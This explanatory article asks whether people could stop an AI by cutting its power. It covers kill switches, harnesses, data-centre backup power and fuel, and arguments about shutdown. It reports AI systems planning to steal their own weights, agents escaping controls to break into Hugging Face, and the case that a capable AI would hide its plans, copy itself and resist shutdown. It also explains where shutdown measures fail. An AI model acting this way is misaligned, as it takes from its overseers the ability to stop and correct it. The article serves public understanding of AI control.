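# Whether people could stop an AI by cutting its power, and whether AIs and robots would share an interest in staying on

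## What it means to cut an AI's power

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, and computers need electricity to run. Many people conclude that if an AI became dangerous, someone could unplug it. How well this would work depends on power supplies, the law, what a machine might do to stay on, and what the AI physically is. A chatbot is a file, a large number of chips running copies of that file, and a lot of ordinary software around them, though it feels like one thing to the person talking to it.

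### The file and the running copy

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a *model*, a neural network made of many simple processing units connected to each other. Each connection has a strength, a number called its *weight*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, describes how training sets these weights. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts them, and after adjustments over a very large amount of data, the model can write software or answer a chemistry question. The developer ends up with a file of weights that sits on a disk, does nothing until someone runs it, and is about as easy to copy as a film.

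To get an answer from the file, an operator has to load its numbers into the memory of computer chips and start the calculation. Each running copy is called an *instance*, and a popular model has many instances running at once.

Cutting the power stops a running instance of an AI at once, or as soon as any backup supply runs out, and erases whatever its chips held in working memory. The file that stores the model's weights survives, just as a saved document survives when a desktop computer is unplugged. Anyone with another copy of the weights and enough chips can start the same model again somewhere else.

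The number of chips needed to run a model varies a lot. Copes, in *Open-weight AI models* (models whose developers publish the weights), describes a model from Meta that would normally need more than 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta also released compressed versions of under 20 gigabytes, which run on a person's own computer without any contact with Meta. Anthropic, which makes Claude, splits each copy of its large commercial models across tens of chips or more, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), its account of some software faults.

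Making a model's weights and using them are separate activities. Copes's *Separate training from inference* describes training as the learning phase, in which software feeds the model data, measures its errors and updates the weights. The software also saves checkpoints from which training can resume, so a power cut destroys only the work done since the last one. *Serving*, or inference, means running the finished model to produce output, and it doesn't change the weights. Serving needs far less computing than training, so a site much too small to train a model may still be large enough to run it. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives the owner good reason to keep spare copies of the weights.

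### One question, from a phone to a data centre and back

*A Day in the Life of a Prompt White Paper* (2026), from the network equipment maker Cisco, traces what happens when someone types a question into an assistant on a phone. The app sends the question over the internet, often with the earlier conversation and some hidden instructions. A gateway checks the user's credentials, and routing software picks a model, a region and a group of servers. The message then arrives at a data centre, a building full of servers, where an ordinary processor breaks the text into *tokens*, pieces of words that the model handles as numbers.

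A scheduler now puts the request into a batch with other people's, because running requests one by one would waste expensive hardware. If the machine is busy, the scheduler may send the request to another one across the building. The specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), only then start running the model. They process the whole question first and then produce the reply one token at a time, and the server sends each token to the phone as it comes.

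In Cisco's worked example, the first token takes about 350 milliseconds to arrive. Queueing takes 120 of these, the GPUs take 180 to process the question, and the network takes only 40. A slow but capable model such as Claude Opus 4.6 needs around 24 milliseconds for each further token, so a 500-token reply would take about twelve seconds, which the phone spends displaying text.

Switching off the phone therefore switches off only a screen. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point about the most powerful AIs that people use, which run in corporate data centres that keep going whatever happens to the phone. Switching off the phone does stop a model small enough to run on it, like the compressed one from Meta, but it stops only that instance.

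Large AI services also run in more than one data centre. Anthropic serves Claude through its own service and through the clouds of Amazon and Google, on three makes of chip. These systems are separate enough that a fault in one may not affect the others. In late August 2025, a bad setting on one group of servers made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, but customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud saw nothing wrong. In late 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its equipment as "hundreds of Kubernetes clusters globally" (quoted in Willison, 2024). A Kubernetes cluster is a group of machines managed by the same software.

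### Agents and harnesses

A model on its own only turns text into more text. An *agent* is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and permission to take a series of actions towards a goal. Ordinary software called the *harness* makes this possible. It calls the model, records what has happened so far, and carries out the actions that the model's output specifies. The harness can run on a different machine from the model, or in a different country.

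An agent can be stopped in at least two places, the model and the harness (the code that calls it), and stopping one may leave the other running. In an interview with USA TODAY, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. If OpenAI's model stops responding, the harness can call Anthropic's, or a Chinese model if no American one is available. Nguyen says a harness takes only 20 to 30 lines of code and concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That goes too far for most cases, because a harness needs a computer to run on, and people who know which computer it is can turn it off. His argument is stronger when nobody can find the harness.

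Developers also build agents to survive crashes, simply because customers want long tasks to continue after a failure. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that kept the harness, the session log and the workspace for running code in one container, a walled-off environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. The engineers then moved the log outside the container, so that if a harness fails, a new one can read the log and resume from the last recorded event. The loss of one server therefore need not end the job.

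*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law handles the interruption of agents, lists the places where someone could intervene and what would keep running after each intervention. If someone stops the model from producing output, other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If the operator blocks one tool, the program may retry or find another route. Cutting the electricity stops the equipment, but it can corrupt logs that investigators would need later, and it doesn't undo effects in the outside world, such as emails the agent has already sent.

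### What people mean by "switching it off"

A *kill switch* is any prepared means of stopping an AI quickly, through software, the network or the power supply. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that a factory can have one big switch for all its machines. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, he says such a switch for AI is "more of an aspiration than a reality". Part of the trouble is that people use the same words for at least five different acts.

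| Act | What stops | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping one instance | One running copy | The weights and every other instance |
| Withdrawing a model from service | The copies that the developer offers to customers | The weights, the developer's other models, any copies in other hands |
| Deleting every copy of the weights | Any future restart of that model | All other models |
| Cutting a building's electricity | Every instance in the building, of whatever model | The weights and every instance elsewhere |
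| Stopping all AI everywhere | Every instance of every model | The weights, unless people delete them as well |

The rows are not cumulative. For example, cutting power to one building may stop thousands of instances of a dozen models without withdrawing any of those models from service.

A company can withdraw an AI model quickly without cutting its power. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic said that day, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that its other models would carry on as normal. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval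 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Customers could not use Fable 5 for nineteen days, but its weights were evidently intact throughout. Even a retired model can remain available. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its website, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Deletion is the only act in the table that rules out a restart, and developers have reasons to avoid it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, partly for research and partly in case models turn out to have interests of their own. *On model weight preservation*, an essay on that promise, objects that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model after cutting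 its power could be reckless, since an outsider might steal them or an AI might smuggle them out. That seems right, and because cutting the power doesn't delete the weights, someone would have to make a separate, deliberate decision to delete them.

For some models, nobody can cut the power to every copy, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that a leak also leaves the developer unable to decommission whatever other people build on the weights.

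An emergency may not require deleting the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes containing an AI that has escaped human control from eradicating it. A contained AI may still exist, but it can no longer operate freely. An AI whose weights were on a disk in a locked room would be contained as long as the room stayed locked.

People already cut the electricity to buildings. Khaleej Times reported that on 1 March 2026 objects struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, and the fire department shut off both the power supply and the generators. Amazon said the power problem was in a single "availability zone", its term for a section of a region kept separate from the others so that they do not fail together.

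The effect of such a cut on an AI service is harder to predict. On 26 December 2024, a data centre belonging to one of OpenAI's cloud providers lost power. From 10:40 in the morning, ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and many of OpenAI's interfaces for outside software failed more than 90% of the time, and ChatGPT did not recover fully until 6:20 in the evening. But the interface for text completions, through which other programs send text to OpenAI's models, worked all day. OpenAI explained that the power failure had taken out databases that ChatGPT relied on, while some of the company's models went on answering requests.

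After the power failure, OpenAI promised to rearrange its systems so that losing any one region would matter less. Two weeks before the power failure, faulty monitoring software had done more damage. It went out to every cluster, overwhelmed the management software in most of the large ones, and took down nearly all of OpenAI's services for about four hours. A company that wants to stop its own models may therefore be able to stop more of them by sending a command to all its servers than by cutting the power to any one building.

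The gap between levels is greatest at the last row of the table. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. He called a worldwide cut-off "an almost impossible thing to do". Much of the disagreement about unplugging comes from people thinking of different levels.

A robot carries a battery, so unplugging it from the wall does not stop it, though many robots have an emergency power-off button. The model that controls the robot may run on board or in a data centre. If it runs in a data centre, the button stops the robot's body but leaves the model running.

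Two questions remain. The first is whether people can cut the power at whichever level the danger requires, given that data centres have backup supplies and copies of a model may run in places nobody knows about. The second is whether the machine would have a reason to stop them. The thesis of *instrumental convergence* suggests it would, because staying on is useful for almost any goal.

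## Three views on whether cutting the power is a safeguard

Everyone in this debate agrees that a chip without power computes nothing, but they disagree about whether people would cut power to the right chips in time. Some think that control of the power supply already keeps people safe. Others think it would fail against the systems that people would most need to stop. A third group thinks cutting the power could work, but only if engineers and governments build the means to do it beforehand.

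### The power cut is enough

In May 1951 the BBC broadcast a talk by the mathematician Alan Turing, "Can Digital Computers Think?", in which he considered machines that might one day think better than people. He supposed that people might keep such machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he mentioned this only in passing and didn't explain how anyone would choose the moments.

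Turing didn't think the switch would settle the matter, either. Even if it worked, he said, people "should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared being overtaken by machines to being overtaken by the pig or the rat. Nobody worries about the animals, he said, because people have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

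In another talk that year, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing said he expected machines to outstrip human powers soon after they began to think. They would not die, they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and at some stage people should expect them "to take control". He mentioned *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines for fear of being ruled by them. Historians disagree about how seriously he meant this. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called it "comic-strip stuff", while others read it as satire with a serious point. Either way, Turing's views give little support to the idea that cutting the power is enough, since he had considered that option and still raised the possibility that machines would end up in charge.

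Barack Obama sounded more confident. In 2016, while he was US president, he guest-edited an issue of Wired and chose Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, for a conversation about AI at the White House. MIT News reported on the conversation when it went online that October. Ito said that a few people saw a fairly high chance of a general AI within ten years. Ito thought, however, that it would first take a dozen or two breakthroughs, and that people could watch for them. Obama replied that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord", ready to pull it out at the right moment. He was laughing, but the exchange contains a real argument. If general AI needs many separate breakthroughs, people will get plenty of warning, and being able to cut the power may then be nearly all the protection they need.

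Donald Trump put it more bluntly. "We'll have a little gear. Boom," he said, as quoted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). He was speaking in an interview aired on 3 September 2026 by GB News, a British channel, after the presenter asked whether AI might turn against humanity. A Bulgarian account, Standart's *Тръмп издаде голямата "малка" тайна за изкуствения интелект*, says he added that people make these machines and that it will always start with people. Trump didn't say what the gear would be or who would hold it.

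The engineering supports them when the AI runs in a single building. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who considers a worldwide cut-off almost impossible, told USA TODAY that shutting off an AI in one building or data centre "could be trivially easy", by cutting its power or blocking its internet connection. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) studied how AI could cause a catastrophe and which safeguards would have to fail first. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they agree that switching a model off is often a practical and effective safeguard when people know what equipment it runs on.

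None of these people set out the whole argument. A careful version might go like this:

1. Every AI runs on hardware that stops when its electricity stops.
2. People control the electricity, and will go on controlling it.
3. People would recognise a dangerous AI before it had done irreversible harm.
4. They would then be able and willing to cut the power to all the hardware it was running on.

Conclusion: people can stop any AI that becomes dangerous, however intelligent it is.

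Premise 1 is the most persuasive because it holds however clever the machine is. A system that could outthink every engineer in a data centre would still stop if a cleaner threw the right breaker, and the cleaner wouldn't need to understand the system or persuade it. Premise 2 also has good support. People run the power stations, repair the lines and replace the chips, so an AI that got rid of its human helpers today would soon run short of electricity, however intelligent it was. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system's achievements depend on the computing, money, tools and human help it can get, and that superhuman performance on mental tasks doesn't by itself make a system an existential danger.

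Premises 3 and 4 are less secure. Obama had Ito's breakthroughs to support premise 3, and Trump offered nothing for either. Vermeer himself doubts premise 4. Shutting down a data centre also stops everything else customers are doing there, and he told USA TODAY that a company is very unlikely to use its kill switch if it isn't liable for the damage caused by not using it.

### It fails against a capable system

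The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), replied to the power-cord argument in a 2015 TED talk. He asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals never flicked the off switch on humanity, since they had reasons to and humans can be killed. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary, able to anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people at almost everything, could do the same and would be better at it. A defender of the power cord can reply that people build AIs and supply their electricity, whereas chimpanzees had no such control over humans. This is a fair point about people's initial advantage, but Bostrom worried that it might not last.

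Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue on the book's website that companies would be slow to cut an AI's power and that a capable AI would quickly make cutting it useless. Companies don't like turning off data centres that earn them money. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies have already seen AIs plan to steal their own weights fairly regularly, and have explained away each case by saying that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived to count. If so, the AIs stay where they are mainly because they aren't yet good enough to leave, and an unexpected jump in capability would remove that protection.

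Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a smarter-than-human AI to conceal its plans until people can no longer respond, whereas Obama imagined that people would see the danger coming and then pull the cord. The AI's operators might not notice when it became capable of escaping. By the time they discovered an attempt, its code could be running in a rogue state's data centre, as smaller and more efficient copies on stolen computers, or on machines that people would be unwilling to turn off. Such an AI would know at least as well as its owners that it depended on electricity, so it would have planned for someone trying to cut the power.

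The Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, came to a similar conclusion in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), though with less emphasis on a scheming machine. It warned that people could have very little time between noticing a danger and being too late to prevent it, as with a gas leak in a rocket. People might also hand over jobs such as running energy grids and then lose the skills to take them back. Some users would fight a shutdown, as people with a stake in Bitcoin would fight an attempt to close it down. And if criminals or terrorists controlled an AI, even one that behaved normally, they would also control its power switch.

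In 2023 officials at the British Foreign Office asked Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?" In his written answer he mostly set aside whether an AI would be motivated to stay on, and listed six properties that could make any system hard to turn off. Each comes in degrees, and enough of any one could make a system very hard to unplug.

He began with *rapidity*. If a system gains power fast enough, people can't react in time even when they have full access to the switch. The usual example is an AI that helps with AI research, so that each improved system speeds up work on the next. Sourbut also cited the very fast growth in computing that ordinary engineering and investment had already produced. He recommended anticipating the problem and building cautiously, and called quicker ways to shut down servers and data centres "a minor palliative".

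*Imperceptibility* makes the lack of time worse. Someone who spots a meteorite years ahead can respond slowly, and someone caught in a flash flood may survive by acting quickly, but a person with neither warning nor speed is in trouble. Sourbut also described a different failure, in which people know exactly how powerful a system is but leave it on because they think it is harmless. Researchers can't yet read a neural network's goals, if it has any, from its weights. They also can't guarantee that it is harmless by observing it, because it may behave differently in situations they haven't tried. He suggested more research into how models work internally, and keeping the ones that are hardest to understand out of high-stakes jobs.

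Engineers deliberately build in the next property, *robustness*. They try to avoid a "single point of failure", a part whose loss brings down the whole system. Sourbut, who has worked in software, says they explicitly discuss how to keep a service running if someone pulls the power supply on some of its machines. After its power failure in December 2024, OpenAI promised to make the loss of any one region matter less. Anyone who wants to stop a system built this way has to find and deal with every point of failure, and Sourbut could see no clear remedy.

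*Dependence* is different because people may choose not to use a switch that works. When governments call a bank too big to fail, they mean its failure would do too much damage to others. An AI could reach the same position if enough jobs or services relied on it. Unplugging it would then be less attractive, and people who stood to lose a livelihood or a comfort would have a reason to oppose it. Sourbut asked who the "we" in "can we just unplug it?" was. He expected dependence to cause trouble before the other properties did, partly through emotional attachment, and he saw large risks in letting people regard AI systems as pets, friends or partners. A society could limit the problem by not relying too heavily on unproven systems, or by planning how to cope without them.

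*Defence* covers anything that could protect a system from an attempt to disable it, including weapons, hacking, propaganda and legal protection. Some of these would deter attempts without being used. An AI might gain control of weapons by breaking into computers or influencing the people in charge, or people might give it control. Sourbut saw no obvious technical answer and suggested general precautions instead, such as better computer security and smaller stockpiles of weapons.

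The last property, *expansionism*, means that a system copies itself, spreads or grows. Exponential growth tends to be slow at first and then very fast, so an expanding system may be hard to notice early and hard to catch later. Every extra copy also makes it more robust. Engineers rarely build things that replicate on their own, but people who write computer viruses do. Software is easy to copy, and people may spread a dangerous AI themselves because they find it useful. To stop such a system, people have to remove the resources it grows on or wait for them to run out, as they do with some wildfires. Sometimes they have to live with it, as with endemic diseases. Sourbut thought that licensing and monitoring computing resources might help, but would probably be "too little too late" once an AI was replicating.

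He also noted that developers have commercial reasons to build systems that are robust, advance quickly and have many people depending on them. Concealment, defence and expansion would be more useful to the AI itself, though people might also cause them through mistakes or malice. Half the properties on his list could therefore arise from normal business without any AI misbehaving, which makes his case harder to dismiss than one that depends entirely on a superintelligence with a secret plan.

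### It works if people prepare for it

Anthony Aguirre, in *Couldn’t we just turn AGI off*, accepts most of this. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means an AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Aguirre warns that AI systems may someday be no easier to turn off than social media or the internet. He also expects a highly competent, goal-directed AI to try to avoid being turned off. But he concludes instead that people need a much better switch.

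In an interview that Fox Business aired in April 2026, Trump was asked whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch and answered that "there should be". This differs from his later assurance that people always have something to stop the machines. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. In the institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), he agreed that there should be a kill switch and explained why it should be in the hardware.

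His reason was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser during testing before its release. His institute's statement also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the testers estimated would take people 20 hours. Aguirre argues that if a model is this good at breaking software, people can't rely on software alone to contain it. Hardware security already lets owners shut down an iPhone remotely, and he says AI chips have the same sort of features. His institute has built prototypes that use them, and he thinks Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could do the same at scale. The institute's position is still that nobody should build highly superhuman AI, even with an off switch.

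The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed something similar in 2024. As Axios describes it, each AI chip would have an operating licence and would not run without valid authorisation. Someone who wants to pull a plug has to find the machine and get to it, but a licensed chip stops unless someone keeps authorising it, so the method could in principle stop an AI that had copied itself to a building nobody knew about. It would fail if the chips in that building lacked the mechanism, and CNAS says that countries would have to coordinate to get it into all cutting-edge AI chips. Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

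AI companies are preparing their own shutdown measures, mostly in software. OpenAI overhauled its procedures after its agents escaped their intended controls in July 2026 and worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It now uses one AI to monitor other AIs' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. When the monitor flags something dangerous, it alerts staff, who have to pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The default is therefore to stop, as with the licensed chip. OpenAI told Axios that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and that the company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

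Salesforce, a business software company, already sells Agent Kill Switch through its MuleSoft division. Without cutting the power, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs to act. The company says the halt stays in force even if the agent tries to evade it. People who favour preparation often focus less on electricity than on other things an AI needs, such as working chips or permission to access other systems.

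The idea also has political support. Congressman Ted Lieu, a sponsor of one of this year's shutdown bills, thinks it "imperative" that AI systems have a kill switch, according to his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has floated making kill switches mandatory. Walid Saad, an engineer at Virginia Tech, told USA TODAY that people could implement the proposals now under discussion, and he expected more safeguards to be in place in two to five years.

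Sienicki and Sienicki want people to prepare a shutdown plan as well as a switch. The plan should identify what to stop and who can authorise it, and predict how the other parts of the system will react. It should also say which services have to keep going and provide a way to supply them without relying on the AI. In their view, a system that runs across many machines and organisations is not inherently uncontrollable, provided that people have built in boundaries and coordinated their shutdown procedures. Switching the AI off is also less disruptive if people keep the skills to do its job and rehearse doing it.

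Together, these measures address much of Sourbut's list. Automatic pauses save time, monitoring makes trouble easier to see, licensed chips could extend a shutdown to spare copies, and fallback services reduce dependence. Defence is the hardest item to address this way, because an AI that can attack its safeguards may attack the new ones too. Sourbut preferred to avoid building systems that people can't unplug. He and Aguirre agree that most of the work has to happen before an emergency, and differ mainly in how much they expect a better switch to help.

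### What the simple argument assumes

Sienicki and Sienicki say the simple shutdown argument holds only if people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They say all three conditions can be met, particularly in systems with clear boundaries and well-tested procedures.

Whether people act "in time" is a matter of degree. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and intervene. These steps can overlap, and an automatic limit can act before anyone understands what is wrong. Late action is often still worth taking because it prevents further damage.

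The right components can be hard to reach even when none are hidden. If the danger comes from a process involving several models, programs and organisations, stopping one may leave the others running, as with a model and its harness. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that harm can come from the way parts interact, even when each works as its designers intended. In that case there may be no single rogue component to unplug.

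The condition about a greater hazard concerns what happens after the AI is turned off. Suppose a health service uses an AI to manage its supplies and has let its older system lapse. Managers would still have the legal authority and physical access to turn the AI off, but they might not dare to. Turning it off would be easy if the old system were still running.

Sienicki and Sienicki go on to express people's capacity to intervene as a function of six factors:

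- whether people can locate the process;
- whether they can observe what it is doing;
- whether someone has effective authority to act;
- whether they can isolate or interrupt the relevant parts;
- how much depends on the system;
- whether independent fallbacks exist.

They don't say how to measure or combine these factors, so the function is really a checklist. It does help show why spare capacity can be good or bad. A spare system that keeps a hospital supplied makes shutdown easier, while spare copies of the dangerous AI make it harder.

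The argument also depends on a fourth condition, that the AI does not work against the attempt. Elsewhere in their study, Sienicki and Sienicki raise the possibility that an AI would resist, though they say it doesn't follow that every capable AI must. If an AI does nothing to avoid shutdown, the other three conditions are engineering and political problems that people can get better at solving with practice. An AI that did resist could undermine all three by hiding the signs of danger, putting copies of itself where nobody would look, and making itself too useful to turn off. A more capable AI would be better at each of these.

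## Whether a data centre stops when its grid supply is cut

Most large data centres would keep running if someone cut their grid supply, because they are designed to. Uptime Institute (2021), which certifies data centres, ends its inspection of a new building with a complete "pull the plug" test, during which the computers must stay on. Whether a grid cut would stop an AI therefore depends on how long the backup supply lasts and who can interfere with it.

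### From the power line to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data centre through high-voltage lines. Transformers lower the voltage, and *switchgear*, a set of switches and circuit breakers, divides the supply among the parts of the building. The current then passes through an *uninterruptible power supply* (UPS), which usually contains batteries, to the racks of servers that hold the chips. Generators beside the building stand idle until the grid fails.

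The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) reacts first. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes the sequence in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. An electronic switch moves the servers to battery power within a fraction of one cycle of the alternating current. A full cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds in the US. A signal also goes out to start the generators. There is often no noise, and the servers don't lose any work.

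The batteries have to last only until the generators are ready. ABB, a maker of electrical equipment, says they typically last between two and ten minutes, depending on their size. That is ample, since Cummins, an engine maker, sells a large diesel generator that can start supplying power in under ten seconds. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. The flywheel keeps the current flowing while a clutch connects a diesel engine. The backup supply must also run the cooling, because the chips would soon overheat without it.

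Engineers also expect some backup equipment to fail. They write N for the capacity a site needs to carry its full load. A site with N+1 has one unit more than it needs, and a site with 2N has two complete sets. Power Magazine's *Understanding Uptime Institute's Tier III Standard* describes an N+1 site in Vietnam with two main supplies and three generators. If both main supplies fail, two generators take over, and the third replaces either one if it breaks down. *Permit YP3329SB*, an environmental permit for a British site with 37 generators, describes a 2N arrangement with two separate supply routes.

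Uptime Institute sorts data centres into four tiers. A Tier I site has a UPS and a generator, and Tier II adds spare components. At a Tier III site, staff can switch off any single component for maintenance while the computers keep working. Each rack has two power feeds with separate cables and breakers, and each server has two power cords. A Tier IV site should also survive an unexpected failure, and Uptime Institute (2020) applies that requirement to the generators while they are carrying the load. Someone could therefore open a breaker or wreck a generator at a Tier IV site without stopping an AI running there.

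### How long a diesel site can run

After the first minute or so, what matters is fuel. Suppose that a site draws 100 megawatts for its chips, cooling and everything else. Cummins' *Generator set data sheet* (2023) covers a data-centre generator that produces 2,680 kilowatts at full load and burns 664 litres of diesel an hour. The site would need 38 of these, plus spares, and together they would burn:

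100,000 kW ÷ 2,680 kW × 664 litres per hour ≈ 24,800 litres per hour

If the site's tanks held 1.2 million litres, they would last:

1,200,000 litres ÷ 24,800 litres per hour ≈ 48 hours

This is a realistic reserve. According to Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022), the company stores enough fuel for up to 48 hours, and ABB puts the usual range at 24 to 72 hours. Power Magazine's guide to Tier III sites gives 12 hours as the minimum. The running time also depends somewhat on the type of generator. With the 2,500-kilowatt model in Cummins' *Generator Set Data Sheet* (2019), the same tanks would run dry after about 46 hours.

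Operators plan to refill the tanks before they run dry, so a diesel site is vulnerable if deliveries are blocked. A tanker lorry holds about 8,000 US gallons, or 30,000 litres (Kelly, *Refueling Diesel*). The 100-megawatt site would burn that in about an hour and a quarter, so it would need 20 tankers a day to run indefinitely. If police closed the road when the grid supply was cut, the site would lose power two days later. If half the tankers got through, it would last just over four days.

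Kelly works for a company that sells gas-fired backup power, so he has a commercial reason to make diesel look bad. His consumption figure is about 12% higher than the 2023 data sheet's, which isn't enough to change the conclusion. He calculates that a 500-megawatt site would need 219 tanker loads to refill a 48-hour reserve, often just after the storm that caused the blackout, when hospitals and utilities would be competing for the same fuel.

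The site could also make its fuel last longer by running less equipment. At half load, the 2023 Cummins generator burns 363 litres an hour, so the 100-megawatt site could run half its equipment for about 89 hours without a delivery. If a dangerous model needed only a small part of the building, someone protecting it could keep the model running even longer by switching off everything else. Two days is already a long time for software to do damage, but a fuel blockade would eventually shut down a diesel site that people had found and surrounded.

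### What happened in Virginia

Northern Virginia has more than 200 data centres within about 30 square miles, and large groups of them have disconnected from the grid at the same time on several occasions. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, and the local voltage fell six times in 82 seconds to between 25% and 40% of its normal level, for less than a tenth of a second each time.

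NERC investigated a drop of about 1,500 megawatts in grid demand and found that all of it came from data centres, and that the utilities had disconnected none of them. The sites' own controls had moved them to backup power. A Reuters report carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025), put the number of sites at 60.

Most of the sustained drop came from a setting that counts disturbances. After a set number of dips, typically three within a minute, a site with this setting switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

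The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) reported that roughly 40 data centres switched to backup power in a similar incident on 17 February 2025, when a high-voltage line malfunctioned. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, again put the lost demand at about 1,500 megawatts.

The largest case so far came on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on another 230-kilovolt line. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid almost at once. This raised the voltage, which caused more sites to disconnect, and total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, roughly what 38 sites of the size in the fuel example would use.

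These events are good evidence that backup systems work quickly, on a large scale and for hours. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of how US authorities might stop an out-of-control system, cites two recent cases in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid, and calls a grid shutdown "at best a weak backstop". The Virginia events are consistent with that judgement but don't fully test it, because the grid was available again almost immediately, nobody was trying to keep the sites switched off, and none of the events lasted long enough to empty a fuel tank.

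They also show a danger of cutting off many sites together. When a lot of demand disappears suddenly, power stations briefly produce too much electricity, and frequency and voltage rise, which can damage equipment or set off further disturbances. PJM brought the July 2026 imbalance back within limits in nine minutes by telling power stations to produce less. A government that wanted to disconnect several gigawatts of AI would be wise to warn the grid operators and do it in stages.

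American officials already count on data centres being able to run without the grid. In January 2026 the US Department of Energy began issuing emergency orders that let grid operators tell large electricity users to run on their own backup generators. The grid operator PJM had such an order during the heatwave at the start of July, and the department extended it on 3 July. The department's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026) let PJM direct sites to run their generators as a last resort before it cut off other customers. Sites would have had to comply with that direction, but the order alone did not move any data centre off the grid. PJM came close to giving the direction on the evening of 2 July.

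In early July PJM warned data centres to be ready to switch to backup generation within 15 minutes. It had not used this authority by late July, according to Hoplamazian (2026), in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*. By then the department had issued six such authorisations since May, for PJM and for a second grid operator further west. The department says the country has tens of gigawatts of backup generation available. The policy assumes that a data centre can keep working after it leaves the grid, which helps in a heatwave but makes it harder to stop what the data centre is running.

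### Sites that make their own electricity

Some AI developers now want data centres to use on-site power plants as their normal supply. *Power First* (Vincent, 2026), a report from an industry conference, describes on-site generation as moving from backup to permanent infrastructure. The Trump administration is also encouraging data centres to bring, buy or build their own power so that other customers don't have to pay for it. PJM has added to the pressure by proposing a rule that would let it order large users that haven't brought their own generation to leave the grid or reduce their demand in an emergency.

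xAI's Colossus, a computing site in Memphis, Tennessee, already has gas turbines. In West Texas, the developer Joulent and the energy company Chevron are planning an AI campus of 2.67 gigawatts, nearly 27 times the size of the site in the fuel example. Power delivery there should begin in 2028.

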